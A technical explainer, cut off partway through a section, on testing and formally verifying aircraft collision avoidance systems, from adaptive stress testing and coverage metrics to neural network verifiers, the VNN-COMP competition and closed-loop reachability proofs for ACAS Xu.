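Adaptive stress testing searches for individual failures, favoring likely ones, rather than estimating the overall probability of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X during development.

Their method turns the search into a problem for reinforcement learning. The learner controls the random numbers in the simulator and, through them, how the pilots fly when no advisory is in force. Its reward has three parts:

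- a bonus if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not
- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of what happened

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the last part favours paths that are likely as a whole. A path whose two steps have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores −3.0, while one with 0.2 and 0.01 scores −6.2. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, requires no access to the avoidance system's internal workings. It builds a tree of possible choices and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well so far, while still trying new ones.

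Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found one from 25 of 100. Plain Monte Carlo simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft case. The 18 percent is the search's success rate. It doesn't measure the risk per flight, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the learner was designed to cause failures. A search that found nothing could still have missed a failure.

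Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft, and a later reversal did not prevent the failure. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory before complying, which pilots rarely do.

The three-aircraft searches revealed a flaw in how aircraft coordinate. ACAS X exchanges "do not climb" and "do not descend" messages between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none gained vertical separation from the others. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

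Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel and rewarded the learner for making one system fail while the other succeeded. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed, arising from 10 and 22 starting positions respectively. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert later than TCAS, which leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

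### Tuning and flight tests of ACAS Xa

Findings like these went back to the developers, who made some adjustments by hand and others by automated optimisation during the 15-month tuning cycle. Running the full set of simulations after every change took a lot of computation. Engineers can reduce this computation with a surrogate model, a simpler approximation that predicts how a change will affect the results.

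Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA figures for a late prototype. The first three rows come from different sets of simulated encounters, and the rest come from encounters based on monitoring of real advisories.

| Measure | TCAS version 7.1 | ACAS Xa prototype | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, US correlated model | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, larger set | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
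| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, late-reversal cases | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Encounters that crossed in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The first row is based on almost 6 million encounters. If all carried equal weight, they included about 1,300 failures with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa, and each count has an error of about 3 percent. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference. Errors in the encounter model could still affect both figures, and more simulations would not remove them.

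Katz and colleagues describe two developmental flight-test campaigns in which crews flew 279 scripted encounters. The engineers used the recordings to correct and validate their simulation tools, learned how pilots reacted to the alerts, and found several performance problems to fix. For safety, the scripts kept the aircraft apart at all times, so these flights could not measure how often the system fails.

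Airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months in normal, unscripted traffic across the United States. This operational evaluation led to changes to the traffic alert logic and adjustments to the tracker. A similar programme for TCAS in the 1980s had uncovered surveillance problems and raised the altitude below which the system stays silent.

Flying cannot replace simulation as a way to measure risk. Espindle and colleagues' figures imply about 0.8 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours when both aircraft have version 7.1 and both pilots respond. By the 3/N rule, ACAS Xa would have to fly about 3.7 million hours without a near mid-air collision to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher.

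### Whether the test data cover the operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned controllers to show that their data cover the ODD. The data have to be representative, with each condition appearing in the right proportion, and complete, with no relevant combination missing. EASA does not say how to quantify either property. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed measures for both in 2026 and tried them on simulation data for HCAS and VCAS.

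Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked on representativeness. They divided the range of each input into bins and compared the share of data in each bin with a target share. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test for such comparisons. With O for the observed count in a bin, n for the total number of data points and P for the bin's target share, the test computes

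χ² = Σ (O − nP)² / nP

and rejects the data if the result is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The test failed because χ² grows in proportion to the number of data points, n. With two bins and target shares of 0.5 each, the limit for rejection at the usual 5 percent level is 3.84. If the observed shares are 0.6 and 0.4, χ² equals 0.04n, so the data pass with 50 points (χ² = 2) and fail with 100 (χ² = 4). The DLR data set for each system had 1.97 million rows. At that size, even shares of 0.501 and 0.499 give a χ² of 7.9 and fail. In the real data, the test rejected the distribution of the time to closest approach in VCAS, even though it matched its target almost perfectly.

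Stefani and colleagues therefore turned to two measures of how large a mismatch is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the target shares P with the observed shares Q:

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

It is zero when the shares agree. For the two bins, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. It reacts strongly to bins that should contain data but are nearly empty. An entirely empty bin would make it infinite, so the team assigned such bins a share of one in a million. The other measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of sample size from the chi-squared statistic:

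V = √(χ²/n)

In the example this is √0.04 = 0.2, whether there are 50 data points or 2 million.

The team rated a divergence below 0.05 as "excellent" and one of 0.5 or more as a "fail". For V, the corresponding limits were 0.1 and 0.4. These thresholds are the team's own engineering guidance and have no regulatory force. The two scales can give different ratings for the same data. The two-bin example is "excellent" on divergence but only "moderate" on V.

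| System and input | Assumed target | Bins with data | Divergence | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS: ownship vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
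| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS: intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight inputs fail on divergence, and of these only the relative heading also fails on V. Filling the bins is not enough, as the relative altitude shows. The data reach almost 90 percent of its bins, but most of the data points lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spreads across 2,800 feet above and below it.

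But the published values of V look too small for the formula. When two distributions are close, V² should be about twice the divergence, as it is in the two-bin example (0.04 and 0.02). The divergence of 0.0236 for the range to the intruder implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the listed value. An extra division by the number of bins inside the square root would explain the gap. If the value for relative altitude was also divided this way, correcting it would change its "good" rating on V to a clear fail. The milder ratings on V are therefore weak evidence that the data are adequate.

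The targets are uncertain too. Stefani and colleagues chose them by expert judgement and acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small relative altitudes, so part of the mismatch may come from the targets. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from surveillance data, the kind of data used to build the US encounter models. The simulations also predate the method and were not designed to cover the ODD.

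Checking one input at a time cannot reveal missing combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, addressed these for VCAS. Dividing its five inputs into bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or about 55 million combinations. The team reduced this number in three steps:

- They ignored the previous advisory and assumed that the intruder flies level, which left 192,000 combinations.
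- They removed states in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in time. At the maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers 533 feet in 10 seconds. Adding the 100 feet that define a near mid-air collision gives a limit of 633 feet at that point.
- They removed states in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

This left 76,416 combinations. The existing data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent. The method also lists every missing combination, so engineers can generate scenarios for them.

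Full coverage of this reduced list would still miss difficult cases. The list omits climbing and descending intruders, which TCAS handled worse than level ones. It also omits the previous advisory, so it cannot distinguish a first alert from a reversal. Aircraft that are moving apart may also be unsafe. In one encounter that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft had crossed in altitude and begun to separate when TCAS issued an advisory that brought them back together. Stefani and colleagues also count a combination as covered once a single data point falls in it, which shows that someone tested the region but not whether the controller gave the right advice there.

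### Collisions that the system causes

A collision avoidance system can lower the overall risk and still cause particular collisions. Espindle and colleagues separated the two effects by running every encounter with and without TCAS. A near mid-air collision is unresolved if it happens in both runs and induced if it happens only with TCAS.

In encounters that would produce 10,000 near mid-air collisions without TCAS, 128 remain and 31 new ones appear when both aircraft have version 7.1 and both pilots respond. The total of 159 gives a risk ratio of 1.59 percent. If one pilot ignores the advisories, 534 remain and 427 are new, so the system induces almost half of the total.

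Improvements to the logic also prevent some near mid-air collisions and cause others. When one pilot does not respond, the upgrade from version 7.0 to 7.1 prevents 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours and introduces about 6 that the old version would have avoided. This is a strong case for upgrading. ACAS X also introduces some near mid-air collisions. In one encounter, its advisories led to one that the aircraft would have avoided under TCAS, which issued no advisory.

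The risk ratio does not show whether the induced cases are unrelated coincidences of timing or the result of a single flaw. The late reversals that contributed to the Überlingen collision were such a flaw, and TCAS had a low average risk throughout the years it operated with that flaw.

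## Proving properties of one neural network decision

Even ten million simulated encounters leave some inputs untested. Because a trained network is a fixed mathematical formula, software can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a region, including those the simulations missed. The statements in this section are open-loop properties, which concern the network's output at a single moment.

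### Turning a safety question into a search

An engineer states a property by giving a minimum and maximum value for each input and describing which outputs would be wrong. The input ranges together define a box. A program called a verifier then searches the box for a counterexample, which is an input that produces a wrong output. The property fails if the verifier finds one, and holds for every input in the box if the verifier proves that none exists.

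*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for 45 early ACAS Xu networks. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, which leaves five inputs: the range ρ in feet, the bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second. The network scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns in each direction, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

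Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The network must not answer "clear of conflict".

- Inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; ownship speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960
- Wrong output: "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores

Property 8 covers an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. A "weak left" advisory is in force, and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The network should either keep "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict".

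- Inputs: 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds between 600 and 1,200
- Wrong output: "strong left", "weak right" or "strong right" scores lower than both permitted advisories

A verifier can handle the "or" in property 8 by running three searches, one for each wrong advisory.

### A network with two units, by hand

The toy controller from the first section is small enough to verify on paper. It computes u = max(0, h) and v = max(0, −h), then scores "no advisory" as u + v, "climb" as 6 − u and "descend" as 6 − v. It chooses the option with the highest score.

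Suppose the property is that the controller never outputs "no advisory" when the intruder is within 250 feet vertically, so −2.5 ≤ h ≤ 2.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each unit and then of each score. Both u and v lie between 0 and 2.5. "No advisory" therefore scores between 0 and 5, and the other two score between 3.5 and 6. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out that the controller chooses "no advisory".

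The bounds are loose because "no advisory" could reach 5 only if u and v were both 2.5, which would put the intruder 250 feet above and 250 feet below the ownship at once. Interval bounds are computed for each unit separately, so they don't account for how the units depend on each other.

Splitting one unit into its two cases restores the connection:

- If u is active, h lies between 0 and 2.5. Then v is zero, so "descend" scores exactly 6 and "no advisory" scores at most 2.5.
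- If u is inactive, h lies between −2.5 and 0. Then u is zero, so "climb" scores exactly 6 and "no advisory" again scores at most 2.5.

"No advisory" loses in both cases, and the cases cover the whole box, so the property holds.

Here, splitting u also settled v, but in the worst case every unit needs its own split, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In their proof, they built logic puzzles out of ReLU units. For three inputs a, b and c that are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) gives 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such "or" statements, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

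### Reluplex and the first proofs

Reluplex made the ACAS Xu networks tractable by delaying splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial solution and repeatedly corrects variables that lie outside their limits. Because a ReLU is not linear, Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its value before the maximum and one for its value after, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. If the value is 0 before the maximum and 0.5 after, the algorithm changes one to match the other, then corrects any variables that this pushes outside their limits. It splits a unit only after five such repairs.

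Reluplex also narrows the possible range of each variable as it runs, so many units never need to be split because their input can no longer change sign. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units settled the rest. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two.

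The table shows the results for the ten properties. The team tested some of them on many networks and others on only one.

| Property | Situation and required output | Held | Failed | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
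| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
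| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 171 questions, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The proofs for property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and the proof for property 6 took 50 hours.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's output disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already hinted at this error, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 occurred because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property had been too strict.

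Many of the same researchers released a successor to Reluplex, called Marabou, in 2019.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers now start from better bounds. Instead of a fixed range for each unit, they carry a pair of straight lines through the network, one above the unit's output and one below it, both written in terms of the unit's input. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two well-known versions of this idea. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number r, the upper line is

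max(0, z) ≤ r(z − l) / (r − l)

In the toy controller, l is −2.5 and r is 2.5 for both units, so u ≤ (h + 2.5)/2 and v ≤ (2.5 − h)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels h and gives u + v ≤ 2.5. "Descend" scores 6 − v, which is at least 3.5. "No advisory" therefore always scores lower, and the proof needs no split. Interval bounds gave 5 for the same sum because they had dropped h.

The line that bounds a unit's output from below can have any slope from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest final bound. Each line still leaves a gap from the unit's true output, and these gaps add up over many layers.

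Branch and bound tightens the bounds by dividing the problem into smaller parts. The verifier usually begins with a quick search for a counterexample, moving from sample inputs in the direction that brings the outputs closest to a wrong answer. If this fails, it computes bounds for the whole box. If these bounds are too loose to decide the question, it halves the range of one input or splits a unit, then computes new bounds for each part. Smaller parts have tighter bounds because fewer units can change sign within them. The verifier discards each part it has settled and keeps dividing the rest.

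Graphics processors can compute bounds for many parts of the problem at the same time. Splitting input ranges in half works well on the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so verifiers split the problem by the states of the network's units instead.

### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets.

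The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2026 main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 and PyRAT third with 1,814. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

The organisers pose 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks and allow 116 seconds for each. All three leading tools gave the same answer to every question, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. On the 45 questions that appear to concern property 1, PyRAT proved the property for every network in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each. That is several thousand times faster than Reluplex, partly because of newer hardware.

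An entry called SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, without any branching. It proved the property in only 54 of the 139 cases where it holds.

The 47 failures are not a count of defects, because the organisers test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which adds 15 cases that Katz, Barrett and colleagues deliberately left out. For example, they did not apply property 3 when no advisory was in force and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for another minute or more, a situation in which "clear of conflict" may be the right answer.

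The ACAS Xu networks are also small, with about 13,000 weights each. On a set of image classifiers that the organisers included for their difficulty, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 questions. Speed is no longer the main obstacle for collision avoidance networks of this size, but it would be again if designers used much larger ones.

### Checking the networks for small drones

Irfan, Julian and colleagues also examined networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020). They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of the system's horizontal table. The standards bodies ASTM and RTCA hold the official version. The networks took up 792 kB, about 1/2,600 of the table's size, and chose the same advisory as the table in 94.4 percent of its states.

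The team did not write properties by hand. It used the table as the specification and checked local robustness, which means that the network's advice stays the same throughout a small region. Wherever neighbouring table points share an advisory, the network should give that advisory at every point between them as well. The check had three steps:

- The team grouped neighbouring table points that had the same advisory.
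- It covered each group with boxes that contained no points from other groups. A typical network needed about 71,000 boxes for its 810,000 points.
- Marabou searched each box for an input with a different advisory. If it found one, the team cut the box into four and repeated the search on each piece, down to a minimum size, to measure how much of the box was free of errors.

For five of the networks, the correct output was always "clear of conflict", so the team left them out. For the other 45, it tested a random 1 percent of the boxes, 36,375 in all. Marabou typically took three seconds per box. Every network had some errors. In the median network, 99.66 percent of the tested volume was free of errors. The figure was above 95 percent for 41 of the 45 networks and 67 percent for the worst.

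These percentages measure volume, and aircraft visit some states more often than others, so an error volume of 0.34 percent could matter more or less in flight than the figure suggests. The boxes also leave out the gaps between regions with different advisories, because the advice has to change somewhere between two table points and the table does not specify where. But a smooth network is most likely to depart from the table in these gaps. Irfan and colleagues concluded that robustness checks alone could not guarantee safety, and went on to analyse whole encounters.

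### When rounding or a bug breaks a proof

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, but computers round every result to a limited number of digits. Rounding affects both the verifier's bounds and the network's outputs. If the scores of two advisories differ by a millionth of a point, the aircraft's computer might select a different advisory from the one predicted by the proof.

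Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so its developers used rounded numbers. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues say this increased their confidence but did not guarantee a correct result. A stricter method is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers say its calculations are sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, though the tool can also use graphics processors for speed.

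Rounding also complicates the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently in another environment, which would include an aircraft's computer.

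Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the verification competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from an older tool, nnenum. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none, and the winner had one, on SoundnessBench, a test set with counterexamples deliberately hidden where the usual searches are unlikely to find them.

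Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a verifier instead reports that no counterexample exists, the user has no such check and must trust the whole verifier. Several research groups are therefore working on verifiers that write out a proof for a much simpler program to check. For the toy controller, the proof would list the two cases, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0, with the bounds on the scores in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the box and that the arithmetic is right, without relying on the method the verifier used to find the proof. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

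Until then, the best evidence for the ACAS Xu results is that three tools from different teams agree on all 186. But the tools share some methods, so their errors may not be fully independent.

### Choosing what to prove

The ten properties cover very little of what the networks do. Property 3 allows 300 of a possible 60,760 feet of distance, 2 percent of bearings, less than 1 percent of headings and a fifth of each speed range. Together, these limits cover about one part in 40 million of the input space. Property 7 covers every input of its network, but it was one of the questions Reluplex could not settle.

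Property 3 also applies very late in an encounter. The two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in under a second. Even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the ownship only about 25 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are already at the same height, no turn can prevent a near mid-air collision. The 42 proofs rule out an absurd answer, but they provide little evidence that the network advises a turn early enough to help.

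Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues make a related criticism in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They point out that the open-loop properties sample parts of the input space without specifically targeting aircraft on a collision course. They consider it much more important to prove that following the network's advice over time keeps the aircraft apart.

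Engineers can check more of a network's behavior by using the table as the specification for every input, as Irfan and colleagues did. They then don't have to think of every property in advance, but any mistakes in the table carry over into the specification. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets also use verifiers to find the inputs on which a network departs from its reference.

Verification can also compare two outputs of a network, for instance to check that a score moves in only one direction as an input grows. The competition's file format began supporting such questions in 2026. In a new set called "monotonic ACAS Xu", four tools found counterexamples to all 50 questions. The organisers had not yet published a description of the set, so it is unclear whether any of these failures would matter in flight.

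Faster verifiers do not help with this choice. Bak and Tran found collisions in encounters involving the same benchmark networks for which verifiers had proved most of the ten properties. Both results can be correct, because a collision develops over many decisions and each property concerns only one.

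## Proving that a whole encounter ends safely

A controller can give reasonable advice at every moment and still bring two aircraft dangerously close. The toy controller from the first section advises a climb when a nearby intruder is below and a descent when it is above. Suppose the intruder is 70 feet below and climbing at 40 feet per second, and the two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in five seconds. The ownship follows the advice at once and climbs at 25 feet per second, so the intruder gains 15 feet on it every second. The intruder is 55 feet below after one second, then 40, 25 and 10, and each time the controller repeats "climb". After five seconds the intruder is 5 feet above the ownship, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

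If the ownship had descended at the same rate from the start, the intruder would have ended up 255 feet above it. The toy controller follows a sensible-sounding rule against descending towards a lower intruder, and in this encounter the rule excludes the descent that would have worked.

A closed-loop property avoids this problem because it concerns the outcome of the encounter. To prove one, engineers have to analyse the controller and the aircraft together. With the ACAS Xu networks, the same loop runs every second:

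1. The system takes in the current state of the encounter.
2. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation select one of the 45 networks.
3. The network scores the five advisories, and the system issues the best one.
4. The aircraft fly on for one second, with the ownship holding its heading or turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
5. The new positions and the advisory just issued become part of the next state.

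A proof has to follow a whole region of states through this loop, and the region soon splits because different parts of it receive different advisories. In an example from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, two advisories are possible at each step. Software that combines every set of positions with every possible advisory has 781,250 sets to handle after ten steps. Tracking which advisory belongs to which set reduces this to 512.

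### Safe regions for vertical advisories

Engineers can avoid following the loop by working out in advance where each advisory is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for the vertical advisories of ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. For each advisory, they described the intruder positions from which no NMAC can happen as long as the ownship complies. They could then check whether the ACAS X table gave that advisory only when the intruder was in one of those positions.

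A climb advisory sets a minimum vertical speed, so the critical case is a pilot who does no more than it requires. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, h its height above the ownship, and c the speed at which the aircraft close horizontally. Let v be the ownship's current vertical speed and V the required one, both measured relative to the intruder, and let a be the minimum acceleration. After t seconds, the lowest permitted path has risen by

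z(t) = vt + at²/2, until the ownship reaches V

z(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/(2a), from then on

Every other permitted path is higher, so the intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally (|r − ct| > 500) or the ownship is more than 100 feet above the intruder (z(t) − h > 100).

The team proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof holds for any parameter values, so developers can reuse the regions for later versions of ACAS X. The team also proved regions safe for pilots who respond late. All the proofs assume that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant.

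Jeannin and colleagues then spent eight days on 480 processor cores checking a development version of the ACAS X table, which had 648 billion stored states. In one state, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second and the intruder is descending at 25. If both continue, the ownship will pass 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship rises another 68 feet as it levels off, while the intruder descends 500 feet, so they pass only 32 feet apart. The advisory causes an NMAC unless a later one corrects it. The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulation and were already addressing it.

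About 15 billion of 196 billion states were outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another advisory. Most of these states are of less concern because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. The team therefore proved the safety of wider regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the NMAC. The number of violations fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delay and accelerations.

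Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the stored states and ACAS X also interpolates between them.

A verifier can check a neural network over a continuous region, even though the network has no stored states. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the proved ACAS X regions to check networks for VCAS, the simplified vertical system. If every advisory the network can give lies inside its safe region, the existing proof covers the rest of the encounter. For level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" each passed the check in about 20 minutes. The check also found an unsafe reversal, in which a network switched from advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to advising a descent of at least 1,500.

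### Following the loop forwards

Engineers can also trace the loop forward or backward in time. Forward analysis starts with every state in which an encounter can begin and computes, second by second, the set of states the aircraft could reach. This reachable set is usually too complicated to store exactly, so the software uses a simpler, slightly larger shape called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no NMAC state, the real aircraft cannot reach one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the NMAC states may lie only in the added margin.

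Backward analysis starts with the near mid-air collision (NMAC) states and searches for the states that could have led to them. It continues until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state in which an encounter could begin.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked forwards in time. They divided the state space into small box-shaped cells and, for each cell, used the verifier ReluVal to list every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. Their method treats each listed advisory as possible at every point in the cell, marks every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats the process from those cells.

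The margin grows at each step. Suppose cells are 10 feet high and the intruder is flying level, 200 to 210 feet above the ownship. The ownship is descending at 8 to 10 feet per second and accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared to follow an advisory to descend faster. One second later, the intruder is 214.1 to 226.1 feet above it. That range overlaps two cells, 210 to 220 feet and 220 to 230 feet, so the next step starts from a range 20 feet wide, although the true range is only 12 feet wide.

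The calculation ends when it marks an NMAC cell or when the set of marked cells stops changing. If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC cell, the proof covers all future time, since every further step would give the same set.

The VCAS proof needed 653,600 cells and about 5.5 hours of processor time. If pilots accelerated exactly as the model assumes, the smallest possible vertical separation when the aircraft lost horizontal separation was 390 feet. When their acceleration could differ from the model's by up to 5 feet per second squared, the smallest separation fell to 101 feet, just enough to avoid an NMAC. When the acceleration could differ by up to 6 feet per second squared, the smallest separation fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

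HCAS, the horizontal system, was much harder because turns link the variables, and it needed 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in each cell for 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The analysis proved that the aircraft are always at least 1,046 feet apart at the one-second checks. They also stay safe between checks, because they close at no more than 385 feet per second and the distance between them can therefore dip by less than 200 feet.

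This proof holds only for an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185, with exact turns and an intruder that flies straight. When the analysis allowed slightly different turn rates, an NMAC became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held even if each aircraft's turn rate was off by up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the over-approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could.

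Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied forward analysis to the larger ACAS Xu networks. They defined ten closed-loop properties, each for a pair of aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude. In the head-on case, the aircraft start 120,000 feet apart and each flies at 600 feet per second, so they would collide after 100 seconds. The ownship can start up to 5,000 feet to either side of its nominal position and up to 200 feet ahead of or behind it. It receives a new advisory every two seconds.

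Two tools, nnenum and NNV, proved that the ownship avoids a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in all ten cases. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV about 39 hours. In two cases, the tools computed different paths. In 1,000 random simulations of one of these, a tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by 243 feet on average and about 1,100 feet at most. Small numerical differences had probably built up until the two simulations produced different advisories. This did not change the safety conclusion, because the aircraft stayed much further apart than the NMAC limit.

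The ten proofs cover wide ranges of starting position, but each covers only one pair of speeds and one relative heading. They also use only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude.

### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe across their full range of speeds and angles. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

- The sensors are perfect.
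- The ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies straight.

They also checked for an NMAC only once a second. A real system should at least be safe under these conditions, because it has to cope with worse ones.

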